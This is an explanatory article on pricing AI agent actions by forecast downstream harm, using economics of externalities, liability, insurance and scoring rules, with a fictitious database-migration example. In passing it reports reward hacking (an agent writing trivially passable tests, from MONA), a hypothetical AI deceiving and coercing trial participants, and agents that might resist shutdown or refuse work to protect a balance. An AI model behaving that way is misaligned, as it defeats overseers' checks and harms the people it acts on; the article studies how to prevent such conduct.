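# Pricing AI agent actions with forecasts of their downstream harm

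## What it means to charge an agent for forecast harm

A forecast charge is a deduction from an AI agent's reward or budget, made when the agent acts and based on a forecast of the harm that the action may cause later. An AI agent is a software system that takes actions by itself, such as running commands, sending messages or placing orders. Its reward is the numerical score it is trained to increase. The charge is meant for agents that plan only a short way ahead. Their score leaves out harm that occurs beyond the period they plan for, and the charge adds a forecast of that harm to the score. There is no standard design. The parts come mostly from economics, where putting a price on harm to others is a century-old proposal, and from statistics, which has exact methods for grading probability forecasts.

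### Agents with a short horizon

Reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward. The ordinary objective adds up reward over the whole course of a task. A short-horizon agent has an objective that stops early. Suppose it takes action *a* at step 1, and let r₁, r₂ and so on stand for the reward at each step. Its objective is then

V(a) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ]

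where E means the average over everything that might happen after *a*, and *m* is the horizon. The agent picks the action with the highest V. A loss at step m + 1 appears nowhere in the sum, so its weight is exactly zero, however large it is. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, use an objective of this form and illustrate it with a treasure at the end of a tunnel. If the treasure lies 100 steps away and the agent sees only 50 steps ahead, it values entering the tunnel at 0. By the same reasoning it would put no negative value on a precipice at the hundredth step.

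A cut-off is harsher than the discounting that economists and engineers often apply to the future. A cut-off at step 50 gives no weight to a loss 100 steps away, whereas discounting by 1 per cent per step still counts that loss at about 37 per cent of its size.

The strictest case is m = 1, where only the immediate reward matters. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, trains agents this way to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through a sequence of steps that its designers would reject if they understood it. In one experiment, an agent first wrote the tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. An agent rewarded only for its current step has no reason to write easy tests to help itself in the next step.

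The same logic works against anyone worried about later harm. A short horizon is a fact about the agent's objective and says little about its knowledge. An agent may predict quite accurately that some records will turn out to be missing in three months and still act no differently, because nothing in V depends on it. (This is an idealisation. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a trained system can carry habits that its reward never directly encouraged, so a real agent might take some care for the future anyway. A designer can't count on it.)

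Developers build such agents despite this blind spot partly because it is convenient. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from the days of GPT-3, Barak and Edelman argue that short-term goals suit the way developers train AI, because people can grade the product on its own merits. They also expect most of AI's usefulness to come from systems with short-term goals, since the real world is too chaotic for very long plans to help much. They argue that systems with only short-term goals cannot aim to take over the world, but concede that such systems can still carry many other risks.

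In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks short-horizon systems could do much of the research needed to make AI safe. But people who give an AI a short task still want to avoid bad long-term outcomes, such as drinking water that is poisoned a century later. He suggests that people could guard against such outcomes through their own reasoning about what a system's actions will lead to. A forecast charge is one way to include that reasoning in the agent's objective as a number.

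### A price on harm to others

A longer time horizon would solve only part of the problem, because the later loss usually falls on someone other than the agent or its operator. An agent whose reward covered only its own gains would still ignore that loss, however far ahead it planned.

Economists call a cost of this kind an externality. Without using that word, the English economist Arthur Pigou described cases in which one person, while providing a paid service to a second, incidentally harms others who cannot enforce compensation. His examples in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, included factory smoke. He wrote that smoke in large towns inflicts a "heavy uncharged loss on the community", in a passage reproduced in Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I*. The factory's accounts include the coal and wages but not the damage to other people's buildings and gardens.

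Pigou also described a case very similar to the short-horizon agent's. A tenant farmer near the end of his lease takes so much out of the land that its yield stays low for years. Early in a long lease, the same farmer has a reason to look after the soil, because more of the damage would come before he leaves.

A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity causes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the modern rule that the rate should ideally equal the marginal external cost, which is the cost to third parties of one more unit of the activity. If an extra tonne of output does 80 of damage to the neighbours, the factory pays 80 for it. A factory that would have gained 50 from that tonne won't make it, and one that would have gained 120 will, though the charge forbids neither. Faivre and Cen note the objection that firms may simply treat such a tax as a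 fee and carry on, which they consider both a strength and a weakness. It is a strength only when the rate is about right, and they list the difficulty of estimating the external cost among the main objections to corrective taxes.

Most of the harm that worries designers of AI agents is possible rather than certain, so the natural price is expected harm, the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Shavell (2010) analyzes this price in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, using a model where the expected harm per unit of activity, y, differs between injurers. Society does best when each injurer stops at the point where one more unit brings a benefit of exactly y, and a tax of y per unit leads the injurer to stop there.

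Shavell argues that a tax authority rarely knows y for each injurer. The danger from an oil tanker depends on its hull and on the coast it passes, but the authority may see only the amount of oil. It then has to charge everyone the average. Safe operators ship too little and dangerous ones too much, and since precautions do not lower the bill, no one in his model takes any. Liability, where the injurer pays afterward, avoids this estimation because a court needs to measure only the harm that occurred. Liability can still fail, for example when an injurer escapes suit or owns too little to pay.

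A forecast charge is a corrective tax of this type with a separate estimate for each action. For an action *a* that may cause a loss of size L with probability p(a), the charge is

c(a) = p(a) × L

and the agent now picks the action with the highest V(a) − c(a). The agent pays at once, whether or not the harm ever comes about. Because the deduction lands inside the horizon and on the agent's own account, it deals with the timing problem and the who-pays problem together.

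Two proposals in machine learning have a structure similar to a forecast charge. In one, *MONA*, agents receive an immediate reward plus an "approval" term, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must not base this estimate on the action's actual effects. A forecast charge would enter the objective in the same place, but the approval term measures general usefulness and does not price harm to others.

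Ng and colleagues' mechanism charges each agent for social cost at every step. It calculates the charge from the agents' own reported valuations, as the highest total value the other agents could have had minus the total they get from the joint action the mechanism selects. But each agent's valuation covers only rewards up to its own horizon. If a loss arrives after every agent's horizon has ended, no agent reports it and the mechanism charges nothing for it. A charge for that loss has to be based on a forecast from outside the agents' own objectives.

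### The database migration

The following example will serve throughout. Its numbers are fictitious and have no basis in real failure rates.

A company asks an agent to move its database records to a new system. The agent can first make a backup so that engineers could restore the records. The backup takes time and storage, which lowers the job's gain from 100 to 70. The agent can also do nothing, for a gain of 0. Moving the records without a backup carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 200,000 to the people whose records are gone. A backup reduces that chance to 1 in 100,000. The loss would come to light three months later, but the agent's horizon ends when the job does.

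| Action | Gain within the horizon | Chance of losing 200,000 | Exact charge | Gain after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate without a backup | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | −100 |
| Migrate with a backup | 70 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 68 |
| Do nothing | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

Without a charge, the agent compares values of 100, 70 and 0 and skips the backup. Exact charges change these values to −100, 68 and 0, so the agent makes the backup. The last column also gives each action's total expected value for everyone, including the people with the records, so an exact charge makes the agent rank the actions as society would.

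The problem is hard to see from experience. In 999 migrations out of 1,000, skipping the backup causes no loss and earns 30 more, so anyone who watched a few hundred of these jobs would probably conclude that the backup was a waste. On average, 1,000 jobs without backups produce one loss, which costs 200,000, and the charges for those jobs add up to the same amount.

### Where the forecast comes from, and what makes it good

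The charges of 200 and 2 assume that somebody knows the probabilities. In practice, the charges have to be based on a harm forecast, which is an estimate of the probability and size of harm from a particular action, made before the outcome is known. One source is a harm model, which is trained to produce a forecast from an action and its context. Another is a forecaster panel, a group of people, AI systems or both who make separate forecasts that an organiser combines. The third is a conditional prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome and the organiser cancels the bets unless the agent takes a named action. Farquhar and colleagues mention methods similar to all three as ways to produce their approval term.

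A forecast from any source needs two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines both for yes-or-no events. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in x per cent of the cases to which it gives a probability of x per cent. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to riskier cases.

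Calibration alone is not enough to set a charge. If half of all migrations have a backup and half do not, a forecaster that gives every migration the average probability of harm, 0.0505 per cent, is perfectly calibrated. But it produces a charge of 101 for both kinds, which leaves the agent with −1 without the backup and −31 with it. The agent therefore does nothing, and a job worth 68 goes undone. This is Shavell's tanker problem again. A forecaster that separates the two actions perfectly can also fail if it states every probability at a tenth of its true value. The charges are then 20 and 0.2, and the agent skips the backup because that leaves it with 80 rather than 69.8. Smaller errors can be harmless, depending on the gains at stake.

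Forecasters also need a reason to report what they believe. A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and the rule is proper if a forecaster expects the smallest penalty from stating its true belief. It is strictly proper if any other statement does worse. Write p for the stated probability of harm, and let y be 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not. The two best-known strictly proper rules are

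Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier introduced the first of these in 1950 because he wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A line of algebra shows why it works. If the forecaster believes that the probability is q and states p, its expected Brier score is

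q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is outside the forecaster's control, and the first is smallest when p = q.

Plausible alternatives fail badly when harm is rare. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, its expected value would be q + p(1 − 2q), which is smallest at p = 0 for any q below one half. A forecaster who believed there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the records would therefore minimize the expected penalty by stating zero, and the charge would be zero too.

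Lower scores are better in the formulas above, but some papers flip the sign so that higher is better. Anyone who wants to pay forecasters can pay a fixed sum minus the penalty. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that Brier's original score, which runs from 0 to 2, is twice what is now usually called the Brier score.

The two rules can also rank forecasters differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four sets of day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. By the Brier score, the Korean Space Weather Agency does slightly better than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. By the log score, the Korean forecasts come last with an infinite penalty, which a forecaster can receive only by giving zero probability to something that then occurs. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable for a rule to give so much weight to small differences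 between small probabilities. The log score's severity is easier to defend for a forecast charge, because lowering the forecast from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 cuts the charge from 200 to 2.

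## Why penalties after the event fail to deter rare catastrophes

Forecasts are difficult to make and check, so a designer should find out whether the agent can do without them. The company could instead wait three months and deduct 200,000 from the agent's reward only if the records turn out to be missing. As with liability, nobody has to estimate a probability, and the average deduction still equals the exact charge of 200.

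An agent that takes full account of a penalty imposed after the event needs no forecast charge. To do that, it must give weight to a deduction three months away, have enough to lose, and know how likely the loss is. A late penalty can fail if any of these conditions is not met, and each failure needs a different remedy.

### A penalty beyond the horizon

A short-horizon agent ignores a deduction that comes three months after the job, however large the deduction is. Increasing it would work if the agent merely discounted the future.

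A similar problem in law is the disappearing defendant, who causes harm and then escapes suit. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that writers have used this term interchangeably with "judgment proof", which properly describes someone who cannot pay, and they propose keeping the two apart. The distinction also matters for AI agents, because if an agent's objective leaves out a penalty, giving the agent more to lose will not make that penalty deter it.

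The company could hold back the whole reward until the three months are over, so that the penalty falls within the agent's horizon. But every training run would then take three months. The agent would also have a reason to plan over the whole period, and its developers may have chosen a short horizon to prevent this.

### The judgment-proof problem

Even an agent that foresees the penalty and gives it full weight may have too little to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this case for people and firms. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that costs others $100,000 the same as one that costs others $30,000, because he loses everything either way.

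In the model, an injurer spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident causes a loss L, and the injurer's assets are K. The best x for society minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that point, one more unit spent on care lowers the expected harm by one unit.

The injurer does a different sum. He pays L only if he has that much, and otherwise he pays K. His expected penalty is therefore

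p(x) × min(L, K)

where min stands for the smaller of the two. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes it in this form. If K is below L, the injurer minimizes x + p(x)K, and he stops when one more unit of care lowers his own expected payment by one unit. But that unit would still lower the expected harm to others by L/K units. With assets of $30,000 and a loss of $100,000, he stops taking care when another dollar of it would save his victims $3.33.

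The cap leads injurers to take too little care, and those with very few assets to take none. It also leads injurers to take up activities they should avoid. In the 1986 paper, Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

The database migration shows both mistakes. Assume that the most the agent can lose is 10,000. Skipping the backup now has an expected penalty of 10 instead of 200, which leaves the agent with 90. Making the backup has an expected penalty of 0.1, which leaves it with 69.9. The agent skips the backup. To change its choice, the difference between the expected penalties must exceed the 30 that it gains by skipping:

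(1/1,000 − 1/100,000) × K > 30

This requires the cap K to be above about 30,300. The 30 is the deterrence margin, which is the extra private gain from a harmful action over the best harmless alternative (here, a nearly harmless one). If the margin is small, a cap far below the full loss can be enough. If no backup is possible, the agent compares migrating with doing nothing, so the margin is 100 and the cap must exceed 100,000.

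| Most the agent can lose | Value of skipping the backup | Value of making the backup | Agent's choice | Choice if no backup is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 69.9 | Skip the backup | Migrate |
| 50,000 | 50 | 69.5 | Make the backup | Migrate |
| 150,000 | −50 | 68.5 | Make the backup | Do nothing |
| 200,000 or more | −100 | 68 | Make the backup | Do nothing |

These figures assume strict liability, where the injurer pays for any harm he causes. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he failed to take proper care. Shavell finds that this gives a stronger incentive, because proper care removes the whole liability instead of making it less likely. Some injurers who cannot cover the full loss will therefore still take proper care. The negligence rule makes little difference for the migration, where the necessary cap falls only to 30,000 because a backup already removes 99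 per cent of the risk.

A cap also removes the reason to limit damage that is already above it. Suppose the agent could protect half the records at a cost of 5. This would cut the expected harm from 200 to 100, but an agent with a cap of 10,000 would face the same penalty either way, so it would save the 5 and leave the records unprotected. In an essay for Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil similarly argues that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt an AI company, the company has no financial reason to care how much bigger the disaster gets.

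### Bounded rewards, budgets and money

An AI agent usually owns nothing, but its developers often limit how large a penalty it can receive. They may clip rewards, counting any value beyond a set limit as the limit, because a few huge values can make training unstable. Clipping at 10,000 reduces a penalty of 200,000 to 10,000. Dividing every reward by 20 would fit the whole penalty within the limit and leave the ranking of actions unchanged, but it would also shrink the difference between the two ways of migrating from 30 to 1.5.

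An agent's budget of money or computing credits has the same effect as assets in Shavell's model. If the company can take only what the agent holds, K is the agent's balance. If the company can only shut the agent down, K is the reward the agent still expects to earn within its horizon, which is close to zero near the end of a job.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) finds it unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter AI agents, because they do not by default value money or freedom. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize." This is a strong objection to fining an agent from outside, but a weaker one to a forecast charge, which the designer subtracts from the quantity that the agent maximizes.

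But Kolt also warns against building human-like interests into agents. An agent that values its own money may have conflicts of interest with the people it works for, and an agent that values its freedom may resist being shut down. Deducting from the score for a single job poses little of this danger, because the score is of no use to the agent afterward. A balance that carries over between jobs is riskier, because an agent that plans far enough ahead to value it might refuse useful work to protect it or look for ways to increase it.

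According to Kolt, incentives also fail to address much of the problem, because AI agents often cause harm through incompetence. His example is a customer service agent that gives wrong information about company policy in an unfamiliar situation. A high enough charge will make an agent avoid a dangerous action even if the agent doesn't know the action is dangerous, but it won't give the agent skills it lacks, such as how to make a working backup.

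The law could instead penalize the company that runs the agent, since companies value money and usually plan more than three months ahead. Shavell discusses this remedy as vicarious liability, such as a parent's liability for a child. It reduces risk to the extent that the liable party has its own assets and can control the injurer. A liable company would have a reason to build a charge into its agents.

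The law currently gives companies only part of that incentive. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that responsibility may be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the business that deployed the agent and the user who gave it the task. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while standards of reasonable care are still emerging.

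### Losses that never occur in training

An agent that learns by trial and error learns only from the penalties it receives. If a migration without a backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss, the chance that *n* of them all go well is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent for 100 migrations, 37 per cent for 1,000 and 5 per cent for 3,000. In a training run with no losses, the agent learns to skip the backup, even if it has a long horizon and unlimited funds to pay penalties.

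An early loss misleads the agent in the other direction. If one occurs in the first 100 migrations, the average result of skipping the backup is −1,900, compared with a true average of −100. That would do no harm here, but a similar accident could deter an agent from a risk worth taking. The penalty's standard deviation is about 6,300 per job, while the true difference between the two actions is only 168. The agent would need about 5,700 migrations without a backup before the typical error in its average fell to half that difference. Increasing the penalty increases the standard deviation in proportion.

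If an agent is charged 200 for every migration without a backup and 2 for every migration with one, it can learn which is better by trying each once.

Developers can also make losses more common in a simulation. If records disappear in 1 simulated migration out of 10, a penalty of 2,000 gives the right average, 200, and stays under a cap of 10,000. But to set the penalty at 2,000, the developers must know that the true probability is 1 in 1,000, which means they have made a forecast and used it in training instead of when the agent acts.

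### How much harm a small budget can cover

A charge replaces a rare large payment with a certain small one, so it makes better use of a limited budget. For a loss L with probability p, an agent that can lose at most K responds as follows:

Effect of a late penalty = p × min(L, K)

Effect of an immediate charge = min(p × L, K)

A late penalty falls short of the full harm when the loss L exceeds the cap K, while a charge based on the expected loss falls short only when L exceeds K/p, where p is the probability of the loss. With a cap of 10,000 and a probability of 1 in 1,000, a late penalty reflects the full harm for losses up to 10,000, and a charge does so for losses up to 10 million. The charge of 200 for skipping the backup is well below the cap, so the agent makes the backup. In a footnote to the 1986 paper, Shavell describes a chemical plant in the same position. An accident could cost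 several million dollars, but the expected loss is only about $100,000, so an operator may be able to pay the expected loss but not the actual one.

However, an agent that starts with 10,000 and adds none of its earnings to the balance can pay 200 only 50 times. If the company takes whatever is left when a charge exceeds the balance, the agent goes back to skipping the backup once the balance falls below 32. With 20 left, for example, skipping the backup is worth 80 and making it is worth 68. An agent with nothing left pays nothing for any action. The system should therefore refuse any action whose charge exceeds the balance.

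The original problem returns when the possible loss is so large that even the charge for risking it exceeds what the agent can lose. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing one billion, the charge should be the expected loss of 1,000,000. An agent that can lose only 10,000 would pay a hundredth of that, and would accept the risk for any gain above 10,000.

With the cap, a dangerous action and a much more dangerous one can also carry the same charge. Suppose the migration put one billion at risk instead of 200,000. The exact charge would be 10,000 with a backup and 1,000,000 without one, but the cap reduces the second charge to 10,000. An agent that is free to do nothing would still do nothing. But an agent ordered to migrate would skip the backup to gain 30 (−9,900 instead of −9,930), creating 100 times the expected harm.

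### Insurance and deposits

An insurer can charge a premium in advance and cover a loss that the agent cannot pay for. A premium equal to the expected harm works like a forecast charge. But people with few assets have no reason to buy cover. If Shavell's injurer has $30,000 and buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of his premium goes toward liability that he would never have had to pay without insurance. In Shavell's model, an injurer who cares only about average outcomes buys no insurance if his assets are less than the possible loss.

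Governments can make insurance compulsory. In the 2005 paper, Shavell considers a person with assets of $100,000 and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. Without insurance, the person expects to pay $1,000. Cover of $500,000 costs a premium of $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm of $10,000. If the insurer can see how careful the person is, the incentive to take care also grows, because reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 in premiums, compared with an average of $100 for an uninsured person.

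The effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can tell if the agent made a backup. If it can, it charges a premium of 2 with a backup and 200 without one, and the agent makes the backup. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured agent gains 30 by skipping the backup. Since every such agent skips it, the premium must be 200, and no migration is worth doing at that price. Shavell shows that compulsory full insurance leads injurers to take no care in this situation, although many would have taken some if they were uninsured. Insurers may be able to check for care more easily when the injurer is software. Kolt notes that developers can design AI agents to produce detailed records of their activities, and an insurer could check those records for a backup.

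Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes the most detailed case for using insurers this way in AI. He argues that premiums make injurers pay for expected losses in advance and over time, so an injurer who could never pay for a catastrophe still has a reason to prevent one. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the subject, though he says it did not fund the research.

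Trout cites studies of environmental damage by Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) and Boomhower (2019) as strong evidence that firms with limited assets behave as the judgment-proof model predicts. He says Boomhower's results also show that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Whether an AI agent would respond the same way depends on whether its objective includes the premium.

Trout also acknowledges that insurers have set prices too low to win customers and have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. Insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's monitoring outweighs moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take less care. He thinks insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that hurt people other than the firm's customers, since customers can punish a firm for unsafe products by going elsewhere. For the largest AI developers, he proposes a compulsory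 scheme limited to catastrophic risks, with a specialist insurer that the developers might own jointly. He does not expect such an insurer to appear without government action.

A simpler option is a deposit, which the company sets aside before the agent acts and loses if harm occurs. Shavell analyzes a similar rule that bars anyone whose assets fall below a minimum. In one of his examples, an activity has a 10 per cent chance of causing a harm of 100, so the expected harm is 10. A third of people would gain 15 from the activity and should take part, while the rest would gain 5 and should not. Requiring assets of 50 deters those who would gain 5, but it also excludes everyone with less than 50. Compulsory insurance costs 10, so it deters the same people but is open to anyone who has 10.

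When insurers cannot observe how much care injurers take, an asset requirement may still work better than insurance, because it leaves injurers' own money at risk. But a short-horizon agent ignores the later loss of a deposit, just as it ignores a fine or the later refund of a charge. For an agent that does look ahead, a deposit of about 30,300 is enough to ensure that it makes the backup, but the company would have to tie up that sum for three months.

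### Punitive damages in smaller cases

Some losses are too large for any insurer to cover. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too severe to compensate. He proposes to "pull forward" the liability for them by adding punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) to smaller cases that arise from the same kind of fault.

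His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. If releasing the system also created a one in a million chance of human extinction, the punitive damages across all such cases would equal a millionth of the value of human extinction. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one plaintiff's share:

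S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total expected harm for which courts could award compensation. E_P measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the expected injury also halves that risk. E_A is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

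If a loss of one billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected loss, N, is 1,000,000. With C_T at 50,000, a plaintiff who lost 10,000 receives 200,000 in punitive damages if the injury has an average connection with the catastrophic risk, and 100,000 if the connection is half as strong.

The scheme still requires a forecast, because someone has to estimate N. Weil suggests testing the AI system to estimate, for each route to disaster, how likely the system is to be capable of taking that route and, if it is capable, how likely it is to do so. The estimate must be based on what the company knew or should have known when it acted.

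Another difficulty is that Weil defines C_T as an expected amount but suggests estimating it from the harm that the system has actually done. The two can differ a great deal when smaller cases are themselves rare. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of a single injury of 500,000 and otherwise none, so the expected compensable harm is again 50,000. Dividing by this expected harm gives punitive damages of 10 million, which average the correct 1 million but may be more than the company can pay. Dividing by the actual harm gives 1 million, which the company pays only one time in ten, so the average is a tenth of what it should be.

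If no smaller case ever occurs, the company pays nothing. Weil concedes that companies may therefore work hard to eliminate small warning incidents while doing little about the catastrophic risk. The last term in the formula is meant to reduce this danger by giving heavy weight to the connection between the warning incidents and the catastrophic risk. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he also accepts that liability handles uninsurable risks badly when warning incidents are unlikely.

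US courts could not apply the scheme as the law stands. The law requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, according to another of Weil's posts, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues against van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who regard liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose combining punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

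Even with better laws, punitive damages would come after the harm, so they could influence a company but not its short-horizon agent. The company would still need some way to change what the agent does on each job.

### Prohibition

The company could forbid migrations without a backup. This avoids all three failures of late penalties, since the system blocks the action whatever the agent's motives. It also requires much less knowledge. Skipping the backup saves 30 and puts 200,000 at risk, so a ban is right if skipping raises the probability of loss by more than 30/200,000, or about 1 in 6,700. The designer does not need to know whether the increase is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 500, because both exceed that threshold.

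A ban on skipping backups has the disadvantage of treating all cases alike. If the company already has a copy of most of the records and only 1,000 is at risk, skipping the backup costs an expected 1 and saves 30. A charge based on forecast harm would let the agent skip the backup, but a ban would waste the 30. Shavell adds that safety rules don't address the harm that remains when people obey them. An agent that makes every backup but pays no charge will still carry out migrations whose gain is less than the remaining expected harm.

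Bans and charges therefore suit different sizes of harm. A charge allows for differences between jobs, provided the agent can pay the exact amount. Otherwise, the company should block the action or send it to a person for approval. With a budget of 10,000 and one billion at risk, the agent cannot pay the exact charge once the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 100,000. A designer who is unsure whether the probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 cannot set an accurate charge, but can still decide to block the action because both figures are above that limit.

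## Deciding which harm counts and against what baseline

A designer has to define harm before anyone can forecast it. The figure of 200,000 in the migration example depends on four choices the designer made: to count the loss to the people whose records are gone, to include a loss that comes to light after three months, to measure it in the same unit as the agent's gain, and to assume that the records would otherwise have survived. The last choice, the baseline, is the hardest, and researchers disagree about it.

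### Whose losses, over what period, in what unit

The charge should cover losses that the agent's reward leaves out. If the reward already falls when the company pays engineers for repairs, the forecast should exclude those repairs, because counting them would penalize the agent twice.

Adding up losses across people leaves out who bears them and how the risk is spread. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000, one to people picked by chance and the other to members of one poor minority. People feel quite differently about the two policies, though the total harm is the same. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person also has the same expected harm as one that gives 1,000 people a 1 in 1,000 chance each of suffering that harm.

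One proposal is to adjust each person's probability of harm before adding them up, to match how people react to risk. But people sometimes exaggerate small probabilities and sometimes ignore them. Exaggerating them makes a risk shared by many people look worse relative to harm concentrated on one person, and ignoring them does the reverse. A charge based on adjusted probabilities would also no longer match the average loss. A plain sum is easier to defend as a price, perhaps with a separate rule against actions that put all the risk on one group.

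The forecast period has to be long enough for the harm to appear. If it covers only the two months after the migration, the correct forecast is zero. A longer period captures more of the harm, but it delays checking the forecast and includes more losses unrelated to the migration.

The agent subtracts the charge from its gain, so the two need a common unit. But forecasts of countable things are easier to check. Forecasters could estimate how many customers will lose records, and the company could convert that number at a rate it fixed in advance, so forecasters wouldn't have to agree on what a record is worth. At a rate of 20 per customer, for example, 10,000 customers make up the 200,000.

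### Harm compared with a default action

Suppose the old system also has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing the records over the same three months. If the agent does nothing, customers face an expected loss of 100, and it isn't obvious whether the agent has harmed them.

The most widely accepted definition in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. The designer picks a default action, such as doing nothing. For each way that events might go, the formula compares how well off the person is with how well off they would have been under the default, and it counts only the shortfalls:

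h(a) = E[max(0, U_default − U_a)]

U_a is the person's utility (a number for how well off they are) after action *a*, and U_default is the utility they would have had after the default action in the same circumstances.

The main example Richens and colleagues use is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments have an 80 per cent survival rate. But nobody who dies after Treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its harm is zero. Half of the patients whom Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10 per cent of all patients. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

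An agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues therefore give it a harm-averse objective, U − λh, where λ is the extra weight on harm. To accept one more unit of harm, the agent requires one more unit of benefit when λ = 0 and two more when λ = 1.

They use an investor called Alice to show how this differs from a general dislike of bad outcomes. She has put $80 into the stock market and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80.

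An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance of the return. With a weight of 0.004 on variance, the trade scores 110 − 40 = 70, the best multiple of the investment scores 62.5 and cancelling scores 80, so the assistant cancels. The trade can only help Alice, but no weight makes the assistant choose it, because the assistant penalizes the trade for market swings that Alice already faced.

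A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. By that standard the trade does no harm, while cancelling would cost Alice money whenever the market did well. The assistant therefore never cancels, and λ determines whether it makes the trade or multiplies the investment. With these figures, λ has to exceed about 12 for the assistant to choose the trade, so harm aversion protects Alice only if the designer sets λ high enough.

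### Which comparison to charge for

For the migration, a designer could charge for every expected loss, for the change in expected loss compared with doing nothing, or for counterfactual harm. The table assumes that the old system's failures are independent of the new one's.

| Action | Every expected loss | Change in expected loss | Counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate without a backup | 200 | 100 | about 200 |
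| Migrate with a backup | 2 | −98 | about 2 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 |

All three lead the agent to migrate with a backup. Charging for every loss works only if the agent is also charged for doing nothing. Otherwise, the agent will refuse to move records between two equally risky systems for a gain of 70, because it would be charged 100 for the move even though the move makes nobody worse off on average.

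Counterfactual harm has a different drawback when it is the whole charge. Suppose migrating with a backup earned the agent nothing and cost it 10. The job would still be worth doing, since it cuts the expected loss by 98. An agent that pays for counterfactual harm would do nothing, because the charge leaves out the customers who are better off. (Richens and colleagues avoid this by keeping the person's full utility in the objective and using harm only as an extra penalty.)

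Counterfactual harm is also hard to check. An auditor can see that records are missing, but not whether the old system would have lost them too. Richens and colleagues accept that outcome data cannot settle such questions without a causal model. The change in expected loss takes fewer assumptions to estimate, because a company with many databases can choose at random which ones to move and then compare loss rates between the two groups.

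They still argue that ignoring counterfactuals is dangerous. They prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will choose a needlessly harmful action in some changed environment. An action is needlessly harmful if another action does less harm and is at least as good on average. A charge for expected losses is an objective of this kind. But the theorem shows only that such an environment exists, not how common it is.

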